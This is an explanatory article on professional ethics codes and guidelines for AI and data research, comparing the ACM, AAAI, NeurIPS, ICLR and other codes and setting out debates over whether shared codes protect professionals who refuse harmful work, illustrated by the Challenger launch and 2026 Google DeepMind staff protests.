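# Professional ethics codes and guidelines for AI and data research

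## What ethics codes and guidelines are, and which ones cover AI and data research

Professional ethics codes and guidelines are written standards for how people in an occupation should do their work. Those for AI and data research come from professional societies, the organisers of machine learning conferences, and associations of statisticians and internet researchers. These standards cover consent from the people whose data a study uses, pay for hired annotators, honest reporting, and the harm a system may cause once in use. Nobody needs a licence to do AI research, so these groups mostly influence researchers through their roles as members, authors or reviewers.

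### The terms

A profession is an occupation whose members work together to serve a shared ideal and hold one another to standards for doing so. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) claims that computing is a profession. It calls its Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct "a contract among ourselves as professionals" and names the public good as the paramount concern (ACM, 2018).

A code of ethics is an authoritative statement of standards that bind people because they belong to a group, according to *An Introduction to the Societal Roles of Ethics Codes* by Laas, Davis and Hildt. All three work at the Illinois Institute of Technology, which has a collection of over 3,000 codes and guidelines. Everyone has a duty not to cheat workers, but an author who submits a paper to NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, also takes on a more specific one. If the project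 used crowdworkers, the author "must respect the minimum hourly rate in the region" of the work.

Guidelines are advice or questions that help a researcher judge a case, and they usually carry no penalties. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), a framework for computer security research, advises researchers to "systematically assess both risk of harm and benefit". A researcher who follows this advice still has to decide how much risk is too much.

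Principles are short general commitments that need interpretation before they can settle a case. For example, principle 1.2 of the ACM code is "Avoid harm", and ACM illustrates how to apply it with a fictional case about a medical researcher called Quinn. Quinn has built a tool that links anonymised genetic results, anonymised clinical diagnoses and public social media posts, and an ethics board has approved the study. Quinn now wants to publish the tool's source code so that others can look for bugs. ACM concludes that the team should first go back to the board, because anyone with the tool might be able to re-identify the people in the data, and the board may lack the technical knowledge to see this. ACM adds that the team should consider releasing the code only on request.

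Principle 4.2 of the same code asks members to "treat violations of the Code as inconsistent with membership in the ACM". Under its complaints procedure, ACM can send someone a letter of admonishment, bar them from its conferences or publications, or expel them. If the accused person contests the finding before the full ACM Council, three-quarters of Council members must vote for a penalty. ACM has used these powers. *Upholding ACM's principles* (2021), in its magazine, concerns repeated violations that ended in loss of membership and a ban.

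A text's title is a poor guide to which of these it is. Laas and colleagues find the usual distinction between a short "code of ethics" and a detailed "code of conduct" hard to defend in theory, since both set special standards and are generally binding. They add that governments sometimes adopt guidelines as a form of regulation and enforce them with fines or by withdrawing research funds. The organisers of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) ask readers not to see their Code of Ethics as prescriptive, but in the same document they reserve the right to reject any work that violates it.

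### What a code is for

In a 1989 article, Mark Frankel divided professional codes into three types. *Ethics Codes*, a background paper from the New York research institute Data & Society, uses the same division. An aspirational code states ideals for members to strive towards. An educational code adds commentary to help members apply the ideals to their own cases. A regulatory code sets rules detailed enough to settle complaints and support penalties.

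Real codes mix these types. ACM's code is meant to inspire professionals, explains each of its principles, and serves as a basis for action against violators. The mix also changes over time. According to Data & Society, ACM's earlier code leaned towards punishment, which caused so many judicial problems that the society moved to an educational model in 1992.

Laas and colleagues list six uses of a code. They consider the most important to be setting special standards where common sense or custom no longer suffices. A code can also teach newcomers how to act, remind experienced people of what they might forget, provide a framework for settling disputes, and help the public understand what to expect of the group. Finally, it can justify discipline or legal liability, because a court can appeal to a profession's formal code when deciding what reasonable care means in that line of work.

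A code may work well for one of these uses and badly for another. If researchers don't open it while designing a study, it doesn't guide the design, but a committee can still hold them to it afterwards and a newspaper can still quote it. Anyone who argues that codes fail therefore has to say which use they fail at.

### How research codes arose

The most influential research codes followed scandals. At the trial of Nazi doctors in Nuremberg, defence lawyers argued that no widely recognised standard of research ethics had prohibited their clients' experiments. The judges convicted most of the defendants but saw enough merit in the argument to set out ten conditions for experiments on people, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The World Medical Association then adopted the Declaration of Geneva in 1948 and the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964.

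None of this stopped abuses in the United States. In the Tuskegee study, government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated to observe the disease. At the Willowbrook institution, researchers deliberately infected disabled children with hepatitis. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, and the commission it created published the Belmont Report in 1979. The report sets out three principles: respect for persons (which includes informed consent), beneficence (weighing harm against benefit) and justice (choosing fairly who bears the burdens of research).

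Federal funding gave these principles force. The Common Rule, a set of federal rules built on Belmont, requires a committee called an institutional review board (IRB) to approve most federally funded research on people before it starts. Data & Society notes that an institution without access to an IRB loses the largest source of funds for basic and biomedical research.

Much computing research falls outside the rules because they protect only a "human subject", meaning a living person about whom the researcher obtains data by intervention or interaction, or obtains identifiable private information. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that tested whether researchers could slip vulnerabilities into the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, without the consent of the volunteers who maintain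 it. When peer reviewers told the researchers to consult their IRB, the board decided that the work was not human subjects research. A leading security conference accepted the paper, and the researchers withdrew it after an outcry. Conferences then set up their own ethics committees.

Computing's own codes began earlier than this history suggests. ACM issued guidelines for professional conduct in 1966 and adopted its first code in 1972, according to Help Net Security's *Capturing the conscience of the computing profession*. A 1973 US government report recommended banning secret systems that collect personal data. Data & Society concludes that computing policy, unlike medical policy, anticipated its problems.

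Despite the early start, revisions were infrequent. ACM (1992) revised the first code after 20 years, producing a list of 24 imperatives, and the next revision came 26 years later, in 2018. Between those two revisions, the Web grew, along with online shopping, social media and the large-scale trade in personal data. Data & Society, writing before the 2018 revision, found the computing societies' advice largely generic. The codes called for honesty and accuracy, which apply to any profession, but gave no specific guidance on informed consent or third parties' access to data.

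### The texts in force

ACM adopted its current code on 22 June 2018 after a two-year consultation. The code has 25 principles, and the explanations under them now mention machine learning. Under the code, professionals who cannot reliably predict a system's future risks should either reassess it frequently as it evolves in use or not deploy it.

Several other codes descend from the ACM code. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) adopted an adaptation on 28 January 2019 that mostly replaces "computing professional" with "AI professional" and changes little else. The organisers of ICLR borrowed from the ACM code in 2020. The organisers of ECML PKDD, a European machine learning and data mining conference, drafted their code, *Ethics* (2026), in February 2026 and trace it through the ICLR and AAAI codes back to ACM's. Agreement among these four codes is therefore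 weak evidence that four communities reached the same view independently.

The codes differ on a few points, including personal information and human participants. Under the ACM code, professionals may use personal information only for legitimate ends and without violating anyone's rights. AAAI asks them to use it in accordance with applicable laws and regulations, which is a weaker requirement where the law is lax. ICLR kept ACM's wording and added that ethical considerations should override technical legality in the use of data. On human participants, ICLR asks authors to assess and report whether they need ethical approval, while ECML PKDD requires approval for any experiment on humans or animals.

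NeurIPS has its own code, with more concrete demands. Authors who create a dataset about real people should ask for explicit consent or explain why they could not. The organisers do not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, and they apply these rules through peer review.

Conferences can act on an ethics code quickly because they decide which papers to accept. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR based two new policies on its Code of Ethics: authors and reviewers had to disclose any use of a large language model, and they remained responsible for whatever they submitted. The main problem in papers was references to publications that do not exist. The organisers used software to look up each reference, and at least three people then reviewed every paper with flagged references. ICLR (2026) reports that they rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference, subject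 to appeal. They turned away 779 of 19,525 submissions without a full decision on the science, a figure that also includes other violations. Nobody had reviewed the code since August 2020, although the organisers had at first promised to do so every year. The old code was still adequate for this purpose because anyone can check whether a cited paper exists. Software cannot check whether researchers follow other parts of the code, such as its request that they give priority to the needs of the less advantaged.

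Three other texts offer guidance without membership duties. *The Menlo Report*, funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, applies the Belmont principles to computer security research and adds a fourth, respect for law and public interest. Its drafters expressly declined to recommend any particular means of enforcement. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2012), a Washington advocacy group, objected that the department should follow existing privacy law instead of adopting principles that nobody could enforce. Sri Ramulu and colleagues found that the department has since archived the report without replacing it. Security conferences still direct authors to it.

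The American Statistical Association's *Ethical Guidelines for Statistical Practice* (2022) have an unusually wide scope. They address anyone who engages in statistical practice, whatever their job title or degree, including data scientists who are not members of the association. They count developing and deploying models and algorithms as part of that practice. The association first issued guidelines in the mid-1990s and did not revise them for about twenty years. Since the 2016 revision, its board has asked for an update every five years, and in 2018 it also requested language prohibiting sexual harassment and bullying (Amstat News, 2023). In August 2025 the ethics committee invited members to contribute to the next version.

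The Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR) published ethics guidelines in 2002, 2012 and 2019, and presents them on its *Ethics* page as a starting point for inquiry and reflection. The 2019 version, called 3.0, covers big data and AI. AoIR still treated it as the latest version at a roundtable in August 2026.

Other professions have updated their codes more recently. Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE, 2026) overhauled its code of conduct in April, citing the rise of AI as one reason. ACM and AAAI, whose members build AI systems, still use codes from 2018 and 2019.

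| Text | Current version | Whom it covers | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM code | June 2018 | ACM members and members of its special interest groups | Admonishment, conference or publication ban, suspension, expulsion |
| AAAI code | January 2019 | AAAI members | Suspension or expulsion |
| NeurIPS code | Undated | Authors, programme and organising committees | Refusal to let the work appear |
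| ICLR code | Last reviewed August 2020 | All contributors, including reviewers, sponsors and attendees | Rejection of the work at any point |
| ECML PKDD code | February 2026 | Organisers, authors, reviewers, attendees, supporting institutions | Rejection of the work, with the steering committee's agreement |
| *The Menlo Report* | August 2012, now archived | Security and other computing researchers, as advice | No penalty of its own |
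| American Statistical Association guidelines | February 2022, next version in preparation | Anyone doing statistical work | Stated aim is to help with decisions |
| AoIR guidelines | 3.0, from 2019 | Internet researchers, students and ethics bodies who consult them | No penalty; a starting point for reflection |

People who write about these codes and guidelines disagree about whether researchers consult them while designing a study or only after making the decisions that matter. They also disagree about whether a fixed code with duties and penalties works better than guidelines that leave room for judgment, and whether codified principles protect the people whom research affects or mainly the professionals who wrote them.

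## The argument that a shared code protects professionals who act well

The philosopher Michael Davis, who wrote the introduction to ethics codes with Laas and Hildt, thinks a code exists largely to protect a profession's conscientious members. Someone who refuses harmful work usually suffers for it if a colleague will do the work instead, but suffers much less if the whole profession follows the same rule. Davis made this argument about engineers in his 1991 article *Thinking Like an Engineer*. *Engineering Codes of Ethics* (Luegenbiehl and Davis, 1992) presents it to students, starting with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

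### Robert Lund's decision

In January 1986 Robert Lund was vice-president for engineering at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets. On the night before the Challenger launch, he chaired a meeting of engineers who unanimously recommended against it. They expected near-freezing temperatures at lift-off and were worried about the O-rings, the seals between the segments of each booster. The rings had eroded on earlier flights, most severely on the coldest one, and Thiokol had done almost no testing below 40°F (about 4°C). If a ring failed in flight, the shuttle could explode.

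The Space Center would not launch without Thiokol's approval, and its staff urged Lund's boss, Jerald Mason, to reconsider. Mason went over the evidence again and decided the O-rings should hold. Lund repeated his objections. Then Mason asked him to think like a manager rather than an engineer, and Lund changed his mind. The next morning an O-ring failed and the shuttle exploded, killing all seven astronauts.

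Luegenbiehl and Davis consider the reading that Mason wanted Lund to set aside his technical knowledge, since engineers know about things and managers know about people. They find it implausible because Mason was an engineer too and had just used his own technical knowledge to re-examine the data. They conclude that thinking like an engineer must involve both knowing engineering and accepting certain standards for using that knowledge, such as how much weight to give safety when an employer wants something else. American engineering societies have written such standards into codes since 1912.

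### Why an occupation writes a code

One explanation of these codes is that engineers imitated law and medicine, which already had codes, to gain the same standing. The dates fit, since the American Bar Association adopted its first code in 1908, four years before the first American engineering society did. But the engineers modeled their code on one written by British civil engineers, and they didn't copy the lawyers' licensing or enforcement. Imitation also leaves it unclear why engineers cared so much about the content, since almost any code would have made them look like other professions.

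Another explanation is a bargain with society, in which the public grants high income and prestige to occupations that restrain themselves. Luegenbiehl and Davis reply that the public already treats engineering as a profession and doesn't much care which of several codes engineers adopt. The early codes also gave a lot of space to how engineers should treat one another. One rule stopped an engineer from supplanting another, which the public had no reason to want and some reason to oppose. (Critics who think codes serve their authors could cite the same rule.)

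In Davis's own view, a code is an agreement among professionals. Engineers, for example, share an ideal, roughly the efficient design, construction and maintenance of safe and useful objects, and they can serve it better together than alone. Each of them faces pressure to cut corners. An engineer can resist that pressure without sacrificing too much only if most other engineers won't take advantage of her good conduct, and the code makes that reasonably likely. ACM describes its code in almost the same terms, as a contract among professionals.

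Professionals don't have to sign this contract to be bound by it. Lund may never have joined an engineering society, but Luegenbiehl and Davis don't think that would have excused him. They compare his obligation to those that courts infer when a person has accepted a benefit, in this case the benefit of claiming to be an engineer. In his entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davis adds that the profession never accepts "I didn't promise to follow the code" as a defence.

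### Refusing as an engineer

Luegenbiehl and Davis ask readers to imagine engineering without a shared standard. Most days would be the same, but now and then an employer would ask an engineer to do something profitable that put other people at risk. She could object personally, but the employer might treat her qualms as a disability, much like a tendency to make mistakes, and find someone without them. Under a shared standard she can object as an engineer, and the employer should expect the same objection from her replacement. Lund, for example, could have told Mason that if he wanted a vice-president who thought like a manager, he should not have hired an engineer.

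Mason could reply that both men's jobs and Thiokol's future are at stake, and that a sensible person weighs these against a code. On this argument, however, Lund would have to justify his exception by pointing to his own interests and his company's. He could not write that exception into the code, because engineers need a code to stop such interests from leading each of them to do what harms everyone. He also could not accept the same excuse from another engineer without weakening a practice that he has good reason to support. His reasons would explain why he approved the launch without showing that it was right.

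The codes told engineers to put the safety of the "public" first, but it was unclear whether that included the astronauts, who were employees of Thiokol's client. Luegenbiehl and Davis argue that rational engineers would want the word to cover people whose lack of information, expertise or time leaves them vulnerable to an engineer's decisions. By this definition, the astronauts were not part of the public for the risk from ice forming on the boosters, because they knew about it and could have called off the launch. But they didn't know about the O-rings, so Lund had to refuse to approve the launch or insist that someone brief the astronauts and let them choose.

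This argument depends on engineers generally acting as the code requires. If they didn't, Luegenbiehl and Davis write, the code would be "a dead letter, not a living practice", and Lund would have only his private judgment to go on. They take the unanimous advice of Lund's engineers as evidence that engineers did act this way. They also say that engineers can follow the code without knowing it exists. Byrne (2000), reviewing Davis's 1998 book *Thinking Like an Engineer*, reports that Davis and his colleagues found this at ten firms around Chicago, where engineers stressed safety and quality but were not conscious of codes.

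Byrne objects that Davis spends as much effort showing how ineffective codes are as arguing that no profession can do without one, and that he writes as if a professional had no duties beyond the code. The second objection doesn't apply to the teaching module, which accepts that people have responsibilities outside their profession. The first is stronger. Engineering societies rarely punish violations, so the protection has to come from employers who defer to professional judgment and colleagues who support anyone who refuses to violate the code. The Challenger case doesn't show that this works, because the launch went ahead even though the engineers agreed with each other.

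### A worked example

An invented example shows how much depends on the colleagues. A manager orders an engineer to approve something harmful. Complying costs her 4, in guilt and in the risk of later blame. If she refuses and a colleague takes over the task, she loses 10, because she may lose her job and the harm happens anyway. If she refuses and no colleague will take over, she loses only 1. Let q be the probability that her colleagues also refuse. On average, refusing costs her

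10(1 − q) + 1q = 10 − 9q

Her loss from refusing is less than 4, her loss from complying, only when q is above two thirds. At q = 0.5 refusing loses her 5.5, so she is better off complying, but at q = 0.9 the loss falls to 1.9 and she is better off refusing.

Her colleagues face the same calculation, so two outcomes are stable. If everyone expects the others to refuse, each risks little by refusing and they all refuse, but if everyone expects the others to comply, they all comply, even if all of them privately think the order is wrong. Publishing a code can move a group from compliance to refusal, but only if people believe that the others will follow the code. A code that everyone ignores does not change q, which is why Davis says that such a code gives no professional reason to obey it. The example leaves out the moral duty an engineer may still have to refuse and bear the loss.

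Refusing also becomes less worthwhile as the number of possible replacements grows. Suppose five colleagues could each do the task and each would independently refuse with probability 0.9. The probability that all five refuse is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 0.59, which is too low for refusing to be the better choice. Laws or licences could help by reducing the loss from refusing alone. If that loss were 5 instead of 10, refusing would be the better choice once q passed one quarter.

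### The dilemma of AI developers

Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021) make a similar argument about AI in *The social dilemma in AI development*. In their example, developers discover that their company's hiring tool discriminates against minorities. Fixing this may make the tool perform worse. The developers tell their managers, who may ignore them or threaten to replace them. Luegenbiehl and Davis would count the job applicants as part of the public, since they cannot know how the tool judges them, but that doesn't help a developer who expects a replacement to finish the tool.

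Strümke and colleagues define a social dilemma as a situation where society would do best if everyone behaved in a certain way, but individuals don't because they would have to sacrifice too much. In their example, a company wants to make a profit and survive, while a developer, as a member of society, wants AI to be ethical but cares more about keeping their job. The researchers based this example on developers who had approached them at conferences, often to ask whether they should risk their jobs over an ethical concern. These conversations are evidence that the problem exists, but not of how common it is.

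The dilemma also arises between companies, because one that holds back alone may lose its market to the others. Strümke and colleagues think the solution has to start with the developers, because no company can gain from unethical work if none can find people willing to do it. They propose a single licensed profession modelled on medicine, with national registers and a code, whose members could lose their licence for unethical work. An employer would then know that anyone hired to replace a developer who refused had accepted the same code. This proposal goes further than Davis's view that engineers have a working profession although most of them hold no licence. It rests on the claim that doctors can refuse unethical orders without fear. Strümke and colleagues concede that medicine's system isn't foolproof, but they offer no data on what happens to doctors who refuse.

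Lund faced one decision, about one launch, and the customer would not go ahead without his company's approval. Even in a licensed AI profession, someone who improves a general-purpose model would often have no such decision to make, because the harmful use comes later and elsewhere. A Google DeepMind researcher told the Fortune reporter Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that "the things I've pushed to improve might be used in very different ways". The researcher was talking about Google's April 2026 agreement to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", which many staff did not know the company was negotiating.

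### Have AI researchers refused work together?

Google staff have protested against military work several times, with different results in 2018 and 2026. In 2018 thousands of them signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for targeting, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it removed that promise from its website in February 2025. In 2026 close to 600 employees signed an open letter against a classified military deal, and the number later reached about a thousand. Google kept the deal and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

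A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs have since weakened staff, and that Google closed many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organise. The Next Web gives another reason: Maven was worth only a few million dollars to a company that made its money from advertising, while classified AI work is now worth tens of billions. If that is right, the 2018 success came in large part because Google had little to give up, and it is weaker evidence that solidarity among professionals protects those who object.

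Signing a letter is also different from refusing a task, and so is signing a petition like the one in which AI company employees asked the US government to help slow the industry down (Euronews, *The people building AI now want governments to slow down*, 2026). The refusals in the Google dispute came from individuals. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on routing power through electrical grids, stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon contract. She used sick leave and holiday, then resigned in October (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026).

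The reasons people gave show how far they are from Davis's picture. Business Today (2026) quotes René Mayrhofer, a Google director who resigned, telling colleagues, "I am a pacifist". This is an objection from private conscience, and Google can answer it by hiring someone who isn't a pacifist. The open letter comes closer to a professional objection. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes its line "As people working on AI, we know that these systems can centralize power". But the signatories were drawing on shared knowledge, and AI researchers have no agreed rule about military work. ACM's "Avoid harm" doesn't settle the matter, since people who support defence work can say it prevents harm.

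Davis also expects other members of the profession to help someone whose employer won't listen. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes looking for that help. He wanted to mobilise prominent researchers at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and he titled the section on the outcome "International Association of Silence on the Ethics of AI". This is one man's account of a dispute he lost, but by that account he did not find the kind of support that Davis's argument depends on.

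Meanwhile, AI companies faced the dilemma that Strümke and colleagues had described. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without limits on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon told the military to stop using Anthropic's products, labelled the company a supply-chain risk and signed deals with seven other companies. As in the worked example, one party refused and others took over the task. Pressure had some effect at OpenAI, one of the seven. After staff dissent, a senior resignation and a customer boycott, its chief executive apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Staff and customers applied pressure at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the staff achieved.

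The most organised attempt to make refusal safe is a union drive at DeepMind's London office. Nolan (2026) reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that 98% of the Communication Workers Union members who voted there in May 2026 backed a bid for recognition. Their demands include an independent ethics body, the return of the weapons pledge and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Byrne noted in 2000 that Davis's aim of protecting engineers who act ethically could sound like a call for a union, although Davis never called for one.

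A right to refuse on moral grounds would give the London staff less than Davis's code is meant to provide. It would let someone refuse alone and keep her job, but Google could still hand the task to a willing colleague. The people at risk would be safer only if many staff used the right at once. The union's campaign included plans for research strikes, in which staff would stop work on products such as Gemini, but Liguori said around the start of December that she was not claiming a strike was close.

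Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that DeepMind's researchers are so hard to replace that the company has had no layoffs in years. The staff she interviewed want a union before companies can say that automation makes researchers replaceable too. If automation does make them replaceable, a joint refusal to do a task will matter less, because the employer can give the task to a machine.

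Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily in May but offered talks, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. The talks produced no agreement, and on 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a UK government body, to clear the way for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a report by WIRED, quotes Google as saying it has acted in good faith and listened both to staff who want a union and to those who don't. Steinhorn reports that staff expect to vote soon. She also reports that, according to employees, DeepMind now argues that a union could bargain only over matters such as holiday pay and hours, not over which contracts and technologies its members work on.

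## The argument that ethics cannot be put into a code

Davis's defence of codes depends on professionals agreeing on a standard. In *The Quest for a Code of Professional Ethics: An Intellectual and Moral Confusion* (1980), John Ladd, a philosopher at Brown University, denied that agreement can settle an ethical question. Judith Lichtenberg defended codes against him in *What Are Codes of Ethics For?* (1996), and people debating AI guidelines have since repeated many of the same arguments.

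### Ladd's case

Ladd sees ethics as an open-ended activity in which people examine problems, give reasons and argue. A principle is only as good as the reasons for it, so neither the members of a professional society nor its board can establish one by voting. They can vote on rules and policies, but calling the result ethics confuses "ethics with law-making". A medical association can likewise vote to recommend a drug, but the vote doesn't make the drug work. Some ethicists now take a similar view of AI. The Ethics Blog (2020), from Uppsala University, reports that Michele Farisco, Kathinka Evers and Arleen Salles see AI ethics as continual reflection and not primarily as principles and guidelines.

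Ladd's next argument applies even if everyone agrees on the principles. Imposing them on other people "in the guise of ethics contradicts the notion of ethics itself", he writes, because ethics presumes autonomous agents, who act on principles they have accepted for themselves. He thinks penalties make this worse. According to a teaching summary of his paper, Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Objections to and Mischievous Side Effects of Codes of Ethics* (2015), a society that attaches disciplinary procedures to ethical principles turns them into legal rules. Its members then conform out of fear of punishment rather than respect for the principle. Ladd still gives ethics the role of judging the rules that a profession adopts.

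He also denies that professionals have special expertise in ethics, or an ethics of their own. In his view, they have the same duties as everyone else, so a lawyer can't justify lying by pointing to the customs of the courtroom. He therefore thinks a code helps nobody, because good people behave well without one and bad people ignore it.

Ladd thinks codes also do harm. Professionals become complacent because they can point to the code as proof that their conduct is ethical, and some people will do only the minimum it requires. A code can also make misconduct look ethical. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives the example of the National Society of Professional Engineers, an American body whose code used to prohibit competitive bidding. The rule presented self-interest as ethics, and the Supreme Court found that it broke antitrust law. Ladd also argues that codes protect professions' monopoly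 and status. A society can use its disciplinary rules to silence members who criticise it.

The last side effect Ladd describes is that codes draw attention away from macro-ethical questions, about a profession's effect on society, and towards micro-ethical ones, about how individual professionals treat clients, colleagues and employers. The teaching summary finds this pattern in Puerto Rico, where the disciplinary tribunal of the engineers' association tends to pursue individuals for bribery and conflicts of interest and pays less attention to how the profession shapes technology and who bears the burdens.

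### Lichtenberg's reply

Lichtenberg thinks the autonomy argument depends on the word "ethics". If acting ethically means, by definition, following only freely chosen rules, then a code of ethics is a contradiction. But a profession could call the same document a code of conduct and lose nothing, because its main purpose is to make some kinds of behaviour more likely. Laws against murder also restrict autonomy, and nobody thinks that is a good reason to repeal them. People care about motives, but Lichtenberg thinks that for most purposes they care more about conduct. Rules can also change motives over time, as American civil rights law did.

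She also says Ladd "mistakes the hold a code has over a person for unthinking compulsion". A code, like a legal system, creates a presumption that people will comply, but good reasons can override it. A professional who disagrees with an important rule can break it openly and explain why, which Lichtenberg calls conscientious noncompliance. This reply also partly answers Ladd's first argument. He is right that a vote cannot make a rule correct, but a rule can give people a reason to act while they are still arguing about it. For example, the 1992 code bound ACM's members during the two years they spent debating its replacement.

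The claim that codes are either unnecessary or useless assumes that people are either good or bad. Lichtenberg replies that most fall in between. They are likely to stray when the temptation is strong, doing the right thing means giving up a lot, the harm to others seems slight and the penalty is small. A researcher with a deadline and a scraped dataset may face all these conditions at once. The disapproval of colleagues can be enough to deter such a person, even without a formal penalty.

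Like Davis, Lichtenberg argues that doing the right thing requires less sacrifice from each person when colleagues do the same. She adds that it achieves more, because a firm that gives up a dubious kind of advertising on its own changes little, but the practice ends if every firm gives it up.

Her most original argument is that people often do wrong because they have never described their conduct to themselves. In her example, a professor who regularly makes passes at his students may know that abusing his position is wrong without ever having thought of what he does as abuse. A code that describes the behaviour makes that thought harder to avoid.

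A code can stop people from excusing their own conduct only if its wording is precise. The American Medical Association's principles, as published in 1989, stated that sexual misconduct "violates the trust the patient reposes in the physician and is unethical". A doctor who was sleeping with a patient could read that and decide that his own case was not misconduct. The 1994 version ruled out that reading: "Sexual contact that occurs concurrent with the physician-patient relationship constitutes sexual misconduct." The codes for AI research contain both vague and precise wording. An author who underpaid crowdworkers can tell himself that he complied with ACM's "Avoid harm", but NeurIPS's rule on the minimum hourly rate is much harder to overlook.

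Lichtenberg accepts that the professor may reject the description, and answers that attitudes change slowly. Her evidence is that men's attitudes to sexual harassment have changed, but law and public argument, as well as codes, contributed a lot to that change. Experiments test the claim more directly by comparing people who read a code with people who do not.

Ladd's point about expertise holds in a narrower form. Lichtenberg says a code can collect the experience of many people who have faced the same hard situations, without claiming that professionals have better moral judgment than other people. In ACM's case of Quinn, for example, it took technical knowledge to see that publishing source code could expose patients. That knowledge gives computing professionals a reason to help write the rules, but no special authority over how much risk patients should bear. Ladd's argument therefore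 supports including outsiders more than it supports having no code. It is not obvious which outsiders to include. Frank and Klincewicz (2024), in *Uses and Abuses of AI Ethics*, still treat who counts as an AI ethicist, and with what qualifications, as an open question.

Lichtenberg's essay suggests answers to some of Ladd's side effects, though she doesn't take them up one by one. She points out that a code can contain both requirements and ideals, which weakens the charge that codes encourage people to do the minimum. The American Institute of Architects, for example, divided its code into broad canons, ethical standards to aspire to, and rules of conduct. It disciplined members only for breaking the rules, so it could ask more of them than it enforced.

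It is harder to rule out that codes make people complacent. A University of Oxford project on codes for AI warns of the attitude that "we've done the ethics", and of researchers who shop around for a lenient review board. It also cites Enron, an energy company that had an inspiring code and collapsed through mismanagement. Enron shows that a company can ignore its code, but not that the code made its managers behave worse.

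Precise wording makes it harder to use a code as cover, but it doesn't help when the rule is self-serving, as the ban on competitive bidding was. Conscientious noncompliance protects dissenters only if the people who judge complaints respect it, and their protection also depends on what the code says. ACM tells members to report signs of risk and accepts that they may have to blow the whistle, so a whistleblower can cite the code in her defence, whereas a society whose code forbade members to damage the profession's reputation could use it against her.

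### The same dispute about AI guidelines

Ladd was writing about professions with members and disciplinary committees. By 2022 governments and companies had published many AI principles, most with no membership or disciplinary committee behind them. Luke Munn, in *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2022), calls these principles meaningless, isolated and toothless.

He argues that the principles are meaningless because their key terms can mean almost anything. The Montreal principles ask AI to promote the "well-being of all sentient creatures", although computing adds to the carbon emissions that harm many of those creatures. A company can define "justice" or "beneficence" to fit a product it has already designed. Ladd had the same worry about codes providing cover, and Lichtenberg made the same complaint about vague medical wording.

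The principles are isolated because the people who are supposed to apply them learn and work in places that ignore ethics. In a survey Munn cites, 12 Australian university curricula covered micro-ethical ideas such as professionalism but not macro-ethical ones such as the good of society. In interviews he cites from five companies developing AI, everyone called ethics important but said their development practices did not take it into account. He also cites an experiment in which ACM's code made no discernible difference to developers' decisions.

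He calls the principles toothless because nothing happens to those who ignore them. In 2019 Google announced an outside council to review its projects against its AI principles, but gave the council no power to stop a project.

Munn goes further and calls the principles dangerous, because they use up money and expertise that could do more good elsewhere. This is his weakest claim, since he gives no estimate of how much they use, and according to *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024), publication of the guidelines peaked around 2018 and interest then fell sharply. He would rather see work on the power structures around AI, consultation with the groups that bear its harms, and practical tools such as audits and standard documentation for datasets, all backed by lawsuits and fines. But he also lists professional societies' codes of conduct among the things that could help, so his target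 is narrower than his title suggests. His view that principles without penalties are useless is nearly the reverse of Ladd's complaint that penalties stop a code from being ethics.

Björn Lundgren replied in *In defense of ethical guidelines* (2023) that Munn had picked bad examples. He thinks AI guidelines are in their "methodological adolescence", and that the better ones already address most of these problems. He relies heavily on one set that turns broad principles into more than 70 requirements.

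Lundgren also thinks some vagueness is useful, and uses fairness to show why. Suppose a lender's tool flags applicants likely to default. In one group of 100 people, 50 would default, and the tool flags 50 people, 40 of them correctly. In another group of 100, 20 would default, and it flags 20 people, 16 of them correctly. In both groups the tool catches 80% of the defaulters, and 80% of its flags are correct. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 reliable borrowers in the first group (20%) and only 4 of the 80 in the second (5%). If the groups default at different rates and the tool makes mistakes, the lender can't make all three figures equal. So the lender couldn't follow a guideline that required equality on every measure, but it could follow one that required it to choose a measure, explain the choice and publish it.

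Lundgren says that regulators and companies have to supply the enforcement that guidelines lack. He compares this to the CE mark on products sold in Europe, where manufacturers themselves certify that they meet legal standards. A company could also publicly commit to a set of guidelines and become legally liable if it broke them. Lundgren finds that the guidelines already include Munn's alternatives. Transparency, for example, appeared in 73 of the 84 guidelines that one survey examined.

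Lundgren argues convincingly that a guideline can be specific. His reply to Munn's point about isolation is weaker. Munn's concern is the culture of technology companies, and Lundgren answers by quoting guidelines that require a good culture. Those quotations are not evidence that anyone meets the requirement, and he concedes that guidelines will not fix an unethical culture. Munn's best evidence is also about what developers do, whereas Lundgren's is about what documents contain.

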